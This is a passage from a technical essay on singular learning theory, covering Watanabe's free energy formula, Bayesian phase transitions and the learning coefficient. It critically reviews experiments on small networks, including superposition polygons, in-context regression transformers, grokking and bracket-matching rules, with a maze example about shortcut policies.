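Let $\theta^*$ be the best setting in the region, and suppose for now that the sample is large enough for the excess loss measured on it to equal the true excess loss $K$. Then

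$$Z_n(U) \approx e^{-nL_n(\theta^*)} \int_U e^{-nK(\theta)}\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The remaining integral is the $Z(t)$ of the previous section with $t = n$, so it is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives

$$F_n(U) = nL_n(\theta^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{constant-order terms}.$$

This is Watanabe's free energy formula, applied to one region. The first term is the total training loss of the best setting, and the second is the complexity penalty. In a regular model $\lambda = d/2$, and the two terms together are the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have used since 1978 to compare models. The multiplicity $m$ matters much less, since its term is only 2.3 with $m = 2$ and 31,000 examples.

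A real sample is noisy, so the excess loss measured on it differs from $K$. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) shows that the noise adds a random term of size about $\sqrt{nK}$ to the exponent. In the settings that matter, $K$ is about $1/n$, so this term is about 1 however large the sample is, and the noise affects only the constant-order terms.

The formula also explains why the LLC estimator of Lau and colleagues uses the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/\log n$. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) proved that the posterior average of $nL_n$ equals the free energy exactly at one inverse temperature, and that this inverse temperature approaches $1/\log n$ as the data grow. The average at $\beta = 1/\log n$ is therefore about $nL_n(\theta^*) + \lambda\log n$. Subtracting the loss term and dividing by $\log n$ leaves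 $\lambda$.

### When the formula holds

The theorem assumes independent samples from a single distribution, and it describes the limit of large $n$ without specifying how large $n$ must be. The parameter set must be closed and bounded, and the log-probabilities must be analytic functions of the weights, which excludes ReLU networks.

It also requires a variance condition. Let $f(x,\theta)$ be the loss at $\theta$ on example $x$ minus the loss at $\theta^*$, so that its average is $K(\theta)$. Near the optimum, the average of $f^2$ must be at most a constant times $K(\theta)$. This limits the noise to order $\sqrt{nK}$. Watanabe notes that the condition holds if the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly or if the best setting is regular, but generally fails otherwise.

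This matters when comparing a good solution with a slightly worse one, because the worse one doesn't reproduce the true distribution. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the formula to agents that learn from rewards. They point out that the variance condition needs a separate check at a degenerate local minimum that isn't global.

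### A simpler solution with a higher loss

Suppose region $U$ contains a simple solution and region $V$ a more complex one that fits better. Write $\Delta L$ for the extra loss of the simple solution and $\Delta\lambda$ for the extra learning coefficient of the complex one. Subtracting the two free energies and keeping only the largest terms gives the log odds in favor of the simple solution:

$$\log\frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)} \approx \Delta\lambda\,\log n - n\,\Delta L.$$

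This is zero at the critical dataset size $n^*$, where

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}.$$

If the simple solution is 0.01 worse in loss and 30 lower in $\lambda$, the right-hand side is 3,000 and $n^*$ is about 31,000.

| Examples | Penalty for higher loss | Saving from lower $\lambda$ | Log odds for the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 30 | 240 | +210 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 276 | +176 |
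| 30,000 | 300 | 309 | +9 |
| 32,000 | 320 | 311 | −9 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 345 | −655 |

The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. Around $n^*$, about 1,000 more examples reduce the simple solution's share of the posterior from 99 percent to 1 percent. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call such a jump a Bayesian phase transition. Since $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, the transition goes from the simpler solution to the better-fitting one.

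Close to a transition, the posterior divides its weight between the two regions, so any quantity that differs between them has a large variance. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) reports such peaks in variance in mixture models, reduced-rank regression and small neural networks. Those experiments increased the inverse temperature instead of the number of examples, but increasing either one gives the data more influence.

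A Bayesian phase transition occurs in the posterior as the dataset grows. A training run often passes over the same dataset many times, so the theorem does not imply that the run will go through the same transitions.

In the maze example, we can use the critical size to estimate how many mazes with moved cheese it takes to rule out the corner policy. Suppose a network learns by imitating a mouse that always goes to the cheese. In 1 percent of the mazes the cheese is not in the corner, and the corner policy's loss is higher by 1 on each of those, so its average loss is higher by 0.01. If the corner policy's $\lambda$ is 30 lower, the transition comes at 31,000 mazes, about 310 of them with moved cheese. If only 0.1 percent of the mazes have moved cheese, the transition comes at about 386,000 mazes, about 386 of them with moved cheese. So the number of mazes that distinguish the two policies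 matters much more than the total.

The difference of 30 is invented. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues derive the same threshold for their shortcut, but they leave both differences as symbols and assume the lower-order terms cancel. If the cheese is in the corner of every training maze, $\Delta L$ is zero and there is no transition to the cheese policy.

### Two solutions with the same loss

With equal losses, the odds in favor of the more degenerate solution grow like

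$$\frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)} \propto n^{\Delta\lambda},$$

apart from a power of $\log n$ if the multiplicities differ. A difference of 5 in $\lambda$ gives a factor of $10^{20}$ at 10,000 examples, before constants. Ten times as much data multiplies this by another 100,000.

Individual settings that fit equally well keep their prior proportions, but the regions around them need not. Each perfect solution has neighbors that fit almost perfectly, and as data accumulate, the neighbors of a less degenerate solution lose posterior weight faster. This doesn't happen in the exact-fit posterior of Mingard and colleagues, because any network that gives all the right answers keeps its full prior weight.

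A loss with two weights shows the effect:

$$K(x,y) = x^2\big((x-1)^2 + y^2\big).$$

$K$ is zero along the line $x = 0$ and at the point $(1,0)$. Near the line, $K$ is about $x^2(1+y^2)$, which rises in one direction only, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Near the point, the factor $x^2$ is close to 1 and $K$ is about $(x-1)^2 + y^2$, an ordinary bowl with $\lambda = 1$. The difference in $\lambda$ is 1/2, so the odds in favor of the line should grow like $\sqrt{n}$.

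We can check this by computing both weights. Take a uniform prior with $y$ between −1 and 1 and a range of $x$ that comfortably includes both solutions. Leaving out the prior density, which is the same for both, the weights are

$$\text{line: } \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n}}\int_{-1}^{1}\frac{dy}{\sqrt{1+y^2}} \approx 1.76\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n}}, \qquad \text{point: } \frac{\pi}{n}.$$

Their ratio is about $0.99\sqrt{n}$. The posterior favors the line by about 10 to 1 at 100 examples, 100 to 1 at 10,000, and 1,000 to 1 at a million, even though both solutions fit perfectly.

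Knowing where the loss is zero is not enough to predict these odds. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) illustrates that two loss functions can have the same zeros but different learning coefficients. If we replace the factor $x^2$ in the example with $x^4$, the zeros stay the same, but the line's $\lambda$ falls to 1/4 and its odds grow like $n^{3/4}$.

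The growth law can also fail when solutions have equal average loss but make different predictions. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) fit an S-shaped curve to data that rise to a plateau and then fall. The curve can match the rise or the fall equally well on average, but not both at once. In any one sample, one match has slightly lower loss by chance, and the difference in total loss grows like $\sqrt{n}$, which eventually outweighs $\lambda\log n$.

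For example, suppose the difference in loss on a single example has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 10,000 examples, the total difference is typically about 50. A difference of 5 in $\lambda$ contributes 46, so chance could easily reverse its effect. This problem does not arise for two maze policies that behave identically in every training maze, because their losses are equal on each example.

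### What the constant-order terms contain

The constant-order terms include the prior density near the solution and the leading coefficient $c$ of the volume law. For a regular solution and a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\sigma$ centered at zero, we can write them out:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(\sigma^2 h_i) + \frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where the $h_i$ are the curvatures. The last part penalizes solutions far from the prior's center. Adding the rest to $\frac{d}{2}\log n$ shows that each direction contributes $\frac{1}{2}\log(n\sigma^2h_i)$ to the free energy. A direction therefore carries the full penalty of $\frac{1}{2}\log n$ only if $\sigma^2h_i$ is about 1.

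These constant terms can move a phase transition a long way. In the example with a critical size of 31,000, the transition comes at about 19,700 examples if the constants favor the complex solution by 100, and at about 41,900 if they favor the simple solution by 100. If they favor the complex solution by more than 210, there is no transition, because the simple solution's advantage from the other terms never exceeds 210. Elliott and colleagues also note that changing the prior can delay or eliminate a transition.

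A constant of that size is plausible. For example, if the complex solution's higher $\lambda$ comes from 60 extra curved directions, each with $\sigma^2h_i = 0.001$, those directions contribute 207 in its favor.

Symmetries add another constant because reordering the neurons produces copies of a function's region, and every copy counts toward the function's total weight. For example, one solution might use 100 different neurons, while a simpler one uses 10 and leaves the other 90 idle, with no effect on the output. Swapping idle neurons produces no new region, so the first solution has $90!$ times as many copies. This adds 318 to the log odds in favor of the more complex solution, which is too much to ignore, although the simpler solution's lower $\lambda$ may still outweigh it.

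More data makes up for a constant slowly, because $\log n$ only doubles between 10,000 and 100 million examples. In the example with a line and a point, if the prior density is 1,000 times higher near the point, the point has more posterior weight until there are about a million examples. Constants can easily decide between two solutions whose learning coefficients $\lambda$ are close, and they matter less as the difference in $\lambda$ grows.

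The prior can also change $\lambda$ if its density falls to zero at the solution. For the loss $w^2$, a prior proportional to $|w|$ raises $\lambda$ from 1/2 to 1. Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice that doesn't depend on the coordinates, can have the same effect. Watanabe notes that this prior is zero at singularities, which makes $\lambda$ at least $d/2$, so singular solutions lose their usual advantage over regular ones.

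### Prediction error on new examples

The free energy of a whole model is minus the log-probability that the model assigned to the data in advance. It therefore equals the total loss from predicting each example using the ones before it. The expected loss on the next example is the increase in free energy from one more example:

$$\mathbb{E}[G_n] = \mathbb{E}[F_{n+1}] - \mathbb{E}[F_n] \approx L(\theta^*) + \frac{\lambda}{n}.$$

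The expected generalization error, meaning the expected loss above the lowest achievable loss, is $\lambda/n$ to leading order. This is how much the complexity penalty grows with one more training example, since $\lambda\log(n+1) - \lambda\log n$ is about $\lambda/n$. The constant-order terms cancel in the subtraction, so a prior can move a phase transition without changing this leading term.

Lau and colleagues estimated a learning coefficient of about 1,000 for their MNIST network. With that coefficient and 60,000 examples, the error is about 0.017 per example. For a regular model with as many weights, the formula would give 15.5, far worse than the 2.3 from guessing among ten digits, so 60,000 examples would be too few for the formula to apply.

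The region with the most posterior weight doesn't always give the best predictions. In the example with a critical size of 31,000, suppose we compute the Bayesian prediction separately within each region. The complex region has the lower expected loss once the two regions' values of $\lambda/n$ differ by less than 0.01, which happens at 3,000 examples. But the posterior favors the simple region until 31,000, because the free energy includes the losses from all earlier predictions. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) makes the general point that choosing a model by free energy and choosing it by generalization loss are incompatible aims.

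The result also concerns predictions averaged over the posterior, whereas training produces a single network. Watanabe shows that in singular models the best-fitting parameters have a lower training loss than the Bayesian average but a higher loss on new data.

Those new data must come from the same distribution as the training examples. Levine observes that, among solutions that fit equally well, the posterior concentrates on those with the smallest $\lambda$, which also generalize best by this formula. If every training maze has its cheese in the corner, and a corner-seeking policy has a lower $\lambda$ than a cheese-seeking one, the corner-seeking policy would have both more posterior weight and a smaller expected error in new mazes of the same kind.

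## Tests in small networks whose candidate solutions differ in loss

If the free energy formula is right, the posterior should jump from simpler to better-fitting solutions as examples accumulate. A training run might pass through similar solutions in the same order. Researchers have tested both ideas in networks small enough that they can recognize each solution from its weights or predictions.

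### Six inputs in two dimensions

Chen and colleagues studied a network with 18 parameters. Its input is a list of six numbers. One of them, picked at random, lies between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero. The network compresses the list to two numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b).$$

$W$ is a matrix with two rows and six columns, and $b$ is a list of six biases. Each column of $W$ is a point in the plane that represents one input. The loss is the average squared error of the reconstruction.

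The network can't keep six inputs fully apart in two dimensions. Chen and colleagues found that the gradient of the loss is zero when the columns of $W$ are the corners of certain regular polygons. They catalogued 18 families of these critical points and worked out the exact learning coefficient for three of them.

| Solution | What the network does | Loss | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | represents five inputs and outputs zero for the sixth | 0.0687 | 7 |
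| Pentagon with a positive bias | represents five inputs and always outputs 1/12, the average value, for the sixth | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | represents all six inputs | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

Most of the pentagon's loss, about 0.056, comes from the input it does not represent. Each learning coefficient here is half the number of directions in which the loss curves. Rotating the whole hexagon leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss curves in the other 17 directions, so $\lambda = 17/2$. In the pentagon, the sixth column and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, which removes three more directions and gives $\lambda = 14/2$. The pentagon with a positive bias does not have these three free directions, because its sixth column must be zero and its sixth bias must be exactly 1/12.

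### Jumps in the posterior

From the pentagon to the hexagon, the loss falls by 0.02055 and $\lambda$ rises by 1.5. The hexagon's weights are also larger, so a standard Gaussian prior adds about 2.75 to its free energy. The two free energies are equal when

$$0.02055\,n = 1.5\log n + 2.75,$$

which gives a critical size of 601 examples.

Chen and colleagues tested this by sampling from the posterior, using ten datasets of each size. They sorted the samples by their number of corners and positive biases. The hexagon became more common than the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

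The losses, the learning coefficients and the prior penalty were all calculated without adjusting anything to match the samples, so this counts as a prediction. The closeness of the match is less impressive, because leaving out the prior penalty changes the formula's answer to about 445, and other constant terms that Chen and colleagues omitted, such as those from curvature, could change it by a similar amount.

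The theory also correctly predicted that the posterior would jump from a square to a pentagon in a version with five inputs. A square with a positive bias has a lower loss than the plain square, but the theory predicted that its higher $\lambda$ would keep it from ever dominating the posterior, and it never did.

The test covers only a narrow range of dataset sizes. With fewer than about 400 examples, the posterior was so spread out that many samples did not closely resemble any polygon. With 4,000 examples, the sampler no longer moved freely between solutions, and most runs stayed where they had started, near the pentagon with a positive bias.

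### Jumps during training

Chen and colleagues then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. When they started near a square, about a quarter of the 30 random seeds led to a jump from one polygon to another. They started another 400 runs from samples of the posterior for 100 examples. The loss stayed level for long stretches, at values that matched the catalogued critical points, and then dropped suddenly to another level.

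They observed eight kinds of jump, and in each the loss fell while the estimated $\lambda$ rose. This led them to propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that for every jump in training between two solutions, there is a dataset size at which posterior probability shifts from one of them to the other. Their calculations support such a shift for six of the eight kinds. The other two involve very degenerate squares, and the predicted shifts come at so few examples that the formula is unreliable.

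The hypothesis can hold even if neither of the two solutions dominates the posterior. One of the observed jumps goes from the pentagon to the pentagon with a positive bias. The formula predicts that the posterior starts to favor the second of these at about 1,600 examples, when the hexagon already has more than 100 million times the weight of either. At 1,000 examples, the number SGD trained on, the formula still favors the plain pentagon by about 30 to 1, so SGD moved to the less probable of the two solutions. If training resembles the posterior's progress, the resemblance is only an analogy in which training time takes the place of dataset size.

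The converse of the hypothesis fails in these experiments. The jump from pentagon to hexagon is the clearest one in the posterior, yet Chen and colleagues never saw it in training. They suggest that it may be possible but very unlikely at any one step. The ReLU is probably the reason. If the pentagon's sixth bias is far enough below zero, the sixth output stays at zero under any small change to the weights, so there is no gradient toward representing the sixth input. This flatness also lowers the pentagon's $\lambda$, so the degeneracy that increases its posterior weight also makes it hard for SGD to leave.

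The rise in $\lambda$ in all eight kinds of jump is unsurprising, because almost any method that moved from higher to lower loss among these solutions would have shown it. Chen and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for all 18 families. In 151 of the 153 possible pairs, the solution with the lower loss has the higher estimate. One of the two exceptions is the hexagon and the pentagon with a positive bias, whose true coefficients are equal.

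The theory also implies that if training follows the order of the posterior's transitions, each successive jump in a run should reduce the loss by less per unit of added $\lambda$, ignoring constant terms. This is a stricter test. The observed sequences fit the pattern, though one pair of jumps nearly breaks it and the comparison relies on noisy estimates of $\lambda$. With the settings used during training, the estimates for the most degenerate squares were negative. Chen and colleagues obtained better values by tuning the step size for groups of similar solutions and discarding sampling runs that had escaped to a lower loss.

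### A general solution that gives way to a specialized one

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, applied the same reasoning to a much larger network with 2.65 million parameters. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which processes a sequence and predicts its next element. Each sequence contains 16 pairs $(x_k, y_k)$. The inputs $x_k$ are random vectors with eight coordinates, and

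$$y_k = t^{\top}x_k + \text{noise}.$$

The hidden vector $t$, called the task, is the same throughout a sequence. The network has to predict each $y_k$ from $x_k$ and the earlier pairs. Carroll and colleagues drew $M$ tasks from a Gaussian distribution before training, and every training sequence used one of them.

There are two good ways to make these predictions. Ridge regression assumes that $t$ could be any vector from the Gaussian. It estimates $t$ from the earlier pairs by least squares, with a penalty on large values:

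$$\hat t = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y.$$

The rows of $X$ are the earlier inputs, $Y$ lists their outputs, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The specialized solution remembers all $M$ training tasks. It averages them, giving task $t_m$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}(y_j - t_m^{\top}x_j)^2\Big),$$

so tasks that fit the earlier pairs count for more. On the training tasks, the specialized solution has the lowest possible loss for any finite $M$, but its lead over ridge regression shrinks as $M$ grows. On new tasks, ridge regression is better.

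After 150,000 training steps, the network behaved like the specialized solution when trained on 128 tasks or fewer, and like ridge regression when trained on 362 or more. With 16 to 128 tasks, it first became more like ridge regression and then less like it. Its loss on new tasks fell for about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks and 14,700 steps with 128, then rose.

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the tradeoff between loss and complexity:

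- With very few tasks, the specialized solution has both lower loss and lower $\lambda$, so the network should go straight to it.
- With an intermediate number, it has lower loss but higher $\lambda$. The network should approach ridge regression first and specialize later.
- With many tasks, the gain in loss is tiny and the added complexity large, so the network should still be using ridge regression when training ends.

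Other researchers had already reported that networks temporarily approach ridge regression, so the explanation came after the phenomenon. The new prediction was that the LLC of networks that end at the specialized solution would rise with $M$ and pass the ridge value at around the number of tasks where this detour begins. The estimates matched both parts of this prediction. This is better evidence than the rising $\lambda$ in the polygon network, because the crossing could easily have come at a different number of tasks or not at all.

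The estimates leveled off above 32 tasks, although they should have kept rising if the explanation is right. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the trained networks only partly implement the specialized solution. They also set $n\beta$ to 30 to keep the sampling stable, while the usual rule, $n/\log n$, would give about 145 even for 1,000 examples. Their estimates therefore describe the loss landscape at a loose tolerance and may rank two solutions differently than the true $\lambda$ would.

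In this experiment, the solution that works on new tasks is the simpler one, and the network loses it with further training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which the simpler solution is an unintended shortcut. A preference for low $\lambda$ helps when the intended behavior is simpler than the alternatives, but more data or training can then make the model worse at new tasks.

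### Where the Bayesian analogy breaks down

For any finite number of tasks, the specialized solution has slightly lower loss, so a Bayesian learner should adopt it once it has enough data. The transformers trained on 362 or more tasks showed no sign of doing so. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations but reach no firm conclusion. The network may be too small to remember so many tasks, and smaller networks did switch to ridge regression at slightly lower numbers of tasks. Training may have been too short, but with 256 tasks the loss on new tasks was lowest after about 30,000 of the 150,000 steps, which left plenty of time to specialize. The network may become less able to change as training goes on.

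They also estimated the LLC throughout training. For some of the lower intermediate numbers of tasks, the LLC spiked at about the time the network moved away from ridge regression, which is consistent with the explanation. For the higher intermediate numbers, the spike was weak or absent, though a general decline in the LLC late in training may have hidden it.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, had found similar declines. They trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and a regression transformer with about 50,000, and divided training into stages wherever the estimated LLC briefly leveled off. In the language model, the stages lined up with recognizable changes:

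- In the first 900 steps, it learned which word fragments tend to follow which.
- By step 6,500, it had learned common longer phrases.
- By step 17,000, it had formed an induction circuit, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current fragment and predicts that whatever followed it will follow again.

Hoogland and colleagues found no notable change in the fifth and last stage. The LLC fell during the third stage, while the induction circuit was forming. It also fell for long periods in the regression transformer, as many of the weights in its normalization layers shrank to zero. The usual account, in which networks reach lower loss by becoming more complex, doesn't explain these declines. A fall in $\lambda$ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full explanation as an open problem.

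This study shows that the LLC can reveal changes in a network that are hard to see in the loss. It is weaker evidence for the tradeoff itself, because Hoogland and colleagues located the stages first and then looked for changes that matched them. They did not predict when a stage would begin or what the network would learn in it, and they leave to future work the question of whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in behavior.

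Daniel Murfet, who worked on all three studies, says in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD has no rigorous justification yet. He trusts changes in the estimated LLC more than its absolute values, and he considers it unclear whether the theory's phase transitions matter in very large models. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) calculates how the posterior's preferred attention pattern, which determines what information a transformer copies from one position to another, changes abruptly as the training set grows. It treats whether an optimizer finds that pattern as a separate question.

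### Other explanations for the same order

Falling loss and rising $\lambda$ can have a common cause. In seven of the eight kinds of jump that Chen and colleagues saw, the polygon network began to represent one more input. Representing another input lowers the loss and also constrains weights that were free before, which raises $\lambda$. Any learning process that came to represent the inputs one at a time would show the same pattern, whether or not volume or degeneracy influenced which solutions it reached.

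Learning speed can also produce the order. Consider the deep linear networks used to check LLC estimates. Suppose one part of such a network has to learn a product $ab = s$ and starts with tiny weights. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-ab)^2$, gradient descent in very small steps gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} \approx s\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} \approx s\,a,$$

so the weights grow like $e^{st}$. If one component has strength 3 and another has strength 1, the weaker one takes about three times as long to emerge. The network learns its components in order of strength, and according to Murfet the estimated LLC jumps with each one. The speeds explain this order without any comparison of volumes.

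A similar explanation might apply to the regression transformer. Every training sequence helps the network learn ridge regression, but only one in $M$ involves any particular task. Memorizing the tasks should therefore take longer as $M$ grows, so the network would also approach ridge regression early and move away from it later. This could explain the timing without the LLC estimates, but it does not explain why those estimates cross where they do.

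Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, also studied the tradeoff between loss and complexity, but without using the LLC. They modeled a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of a general solution and a memorizing one, with the weighting determined by the loss and complexity of each. After they fitted the model's three free parameters on some combinations of task number and training time, it predicted the transformer's behavior on others almost perfectly, in three kinds of problem. They also predicted that the time before memorization takes over would grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and their experiments agreed. These results support some kind of tradeoff, but they don't show that $\lambda$ is the right measure of complexity, because the model never uses the network's weights.

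Competition between solutions may only partly explain how they develop. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) examined transformers that could either read an answer from the sequence or recall it from their weights. The final strategy combined elements of both. The two strategies also helped each other develop, which may be why one appeared for a while even though the other eventually dominated. If so, the order in which solutions appear depends partly on which mechanisms they share, and this can't be seen by comparing their separate losses and learning coefficients.

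Solutions with equal loss allow a cleaner test of degeneracy, because a learner gains nothing in fit by moving from one to the other.

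## Tests in small networks whose candidate solutions fit the training data equally well

A convincing test would estimate λ for each solution, predict which one training will find, and count how often the prediction is right. Researchers have come closest in two settings. In modular arithmetic, a network can memorize its training examples or learn the general rule. In a bracket-matching task, two rules give the same answers on every training example but different answers on other strings, much like the cheese and corner policies.

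### Grokking as a choice between two solutions

*Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) interprets grokking as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with almost the same training loss. In this account, the generalizing solution has the lower λ and therefore more posterior weight.

Watanabe's formula links low λ to good generalization only for predictions averaged over the posterior. For a single trained network, *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on generalization error that is smaller near best-fitting solutions with a lower LLC. But a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, so a solution with a higher LLC can still generalize better.

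Cullen and colleagues chose a network simple enough for exact calculation. It receives two whole numbers below a prime $p$ and has to output their sum modulo $p$. The input $x$ has $2p$ coordinates, one for each possible value of each number. The network has one hidden layer of $K$ neurons, which square their inputs, and it gives each possible answer $k$ a score:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} v_{kj}\,(w_j^{\top}x)^2.$$

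For the memorizing solution, they assume that the first layer keeps its random starting weights $w_j$ and that only the output weights $v_{kj}$ adapt, which they call the lazy regime. The network is then a linear regression with $pK$ adjustable weights, each of which adds at most 1/2 to the learning coefficient. When $K$ is well below $p^2$, this gives

$$\lambda_{\text{lazy}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,pK.$$

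For the generalizing solution, the first layer has learned useful features. Let $K_{\text{eff}}$ be the number of neurons whose outgoing weights are not all zero. Under some non-degeneracy conditions,

$$\lambda_{\text{feature}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,K_{\text{eff}}\,(3p-1).$$

Each active neuron has $2p$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights, and rescaling them against each other gives one flat direction.

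Under these formulas, which solution has the lower λ depends on how many neurons the generalizing solution uses. With $p = 53$ and 1,024 neurons, as in one of Cullen and colleagues' main runs, the lazy solution's λ is at most 27,136. Each active neuron adds 79 to the generalizing solution's λ, so that λ is below this bound only if the solution uses at most 343 of the 1,024 neurons. If it uses all of them, its λ is 80,896, about three times the bound. The experiments make it doubtful that the generalizing solution uses a small, fixed number of neurons. Networks of every width eventually generalized, but their final LLC estimates grew in proportion to the width. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a wide network does not simply contain the small network's solution plus idle neurons.

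The lazy formula also describes the memorizing solution poorly. It leaves out the first-layer weights, which real training can change, and counting them could raise that solution's λ above the generalizing one's. The theorem also assumes that the lazy solution fits all $p^2$ pairs, including those held out of training. With a random first layer, this generally takes about as many neurons as there are pairs, or 2,809 for $p = 53$. A network that fit every pair would answer the held-out ones correctly, so it would not be memorizing.

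### The LLC while a network groks

In their baseline setup, Cullen and colleagues trained on 40 percent of the pairs for 100,000 passes through the data. They estimated the LLC from the training pairs alone, yet it closely followed the loss on unseen pairs and fell as the network began to generalize. They saw this across several values of $p$, network width, learning rate and weight decay. The estimates therefore contain information about generalization that the training loss lacks.

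The estimates are less useful for testing the formulas. At the end of training they grew linearly with $p$ and with $K$, as the formula for the generalizing solution implies when all neurons are active. But the lazy value $pK/2$ also grows linearly with both, so the linear growth doesn't show that the two solutions differ in λ. The absolute values can't show this either, because they changed by orders of magnitude with the tether and the step size.

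With the settings Cullen and colleagues used, $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 5$, a direction counts for half its full weight only if its curvature reaches about 0.17. The estimates could therefore have fallen just because the loss became less curved.

Weight decay could produce such a change and also cause the move to the generalizing solution. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, which amounts to adding a penalty on their size,

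$$\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(\|W\|^2 + \|V\|^2\big),$$

to the training loss. Two solutions with equal loss can have different penalties. In the Bayesian account, weight decay acts as a Gaussian prior and affects only the constant-order terms of the free energy. In training it can matter much more, because once the loss is nearly zero, the penalty supplies much of the remaining gradient. If the generalizing solution has smaller weights, this gradient leads toward it whatever its λ. Earlier work that Cullen and colleagues cite found that constraining the size of the weights can suppress or induce grokking.

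They also found that networks trained with higher learning rates had a smaller total gap between training and validation accuracy over the run, and a lower peak LLC. They suggest that large steps steer training away from sharp solutions, though they call this an interpretation, not a derivation. Part of the result has a simpler explanation. A network that takes the same route with steps twice as large needs half as many steps to get from memorizing to generalizing, so the total gap shrinks even though the network visits the same solutions.

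Networks do not always learn the generalizing solution. Cullen and colleagues varied the number of training pairs and found that networks needed roughly 2.5 to 3 times $p \log p$ pairs to grok. For $p = 53$, that is about 530 to 630 of the 2,809 possible pairs. Networks trained on fewer pairs didn't generalize.

### Five hundred attempts at modular addition

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, also with 40 percent of the pairs. Of these, 168 (34 percent) grokked. In the other 332, the generalizing solution may not have had lower free energy, or training may not have reached it in the time allowed. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities because Lakkapragada estimated λ only in networks that had grokked, once before and once after the transition.

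To predict how long grokking takes, Lakkapragada proposed that the delay depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the memorizing and the generalizing network, by analogy with the Arrhenius law for chemical reactions. Among the 168 networks, a plot of the logarithm of the delay against this change had a negative slope, which Lakkapragada counts as consistent with the proposal. The fit was poor, so the change in free energy is a weak predictor of when a particular network will grok. It is also unclear which slope the proposal predicts. Lakkapragada defines the change as the earlier free energy minus the later one but says it is negative, which would mean that free energy rises when a network groks.

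A second test, with 60 runs of a small network like the one that forms polygons, was inconclusive. The slope changed sign depending on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

Cullen and colleagues expect memorizing solutions to have a higher λ than generalizing ones, but Lakkapragada mentions a sine-fitting problem where the opposite held. A wide ReLU network that memorized the training data had a lower estimated LLC than a linear model built from sine waves, which generalized. The two models had different architectures, so they were not solutions in the same parameter space. Still, memorizing networks evidently don't always have a high λ, because a large network can have many redundant weights whatever function it computes.

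### Two rules for brackets

Modular addition differs from the problem of rival goals in one important way. The memorizing network makes errors on new pairs from the same task, so ordinary validation exposes it. The bracket task removes this difference. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small transformers to label strings of up to 40 round brackets as true or false. Two rules fit all the training data:

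- Equal-Count accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nested also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

Both rules accept `(())` and reject `(()`. They disagree on `())(`, which has as many opening as closing parentheses but in the wrong order. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of training and used 1,000 of them as a test. They scored a network by the share it rejected, so a network that follows Nested scores 1 and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0.

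The experiment used 270 networks, with one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay. Each combination had 15 runs, from five sets of starting weights and three orderings of the data. All networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind as the training data. On the excluded strings, most clustered around one of the two rules.

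The experiment also produced an unexpected third cluster. Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay classified the excluded strings only by whether the first bracket was an opening one. This shortcut gives the wrong answer on half of the false training strings, so these networks must have used something better on the training data. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut formed early and that the networks learned to suppress it on the kinds of string they saw in training. Comparing λ between only the two expected rules can't account for an unexpected third behavior.

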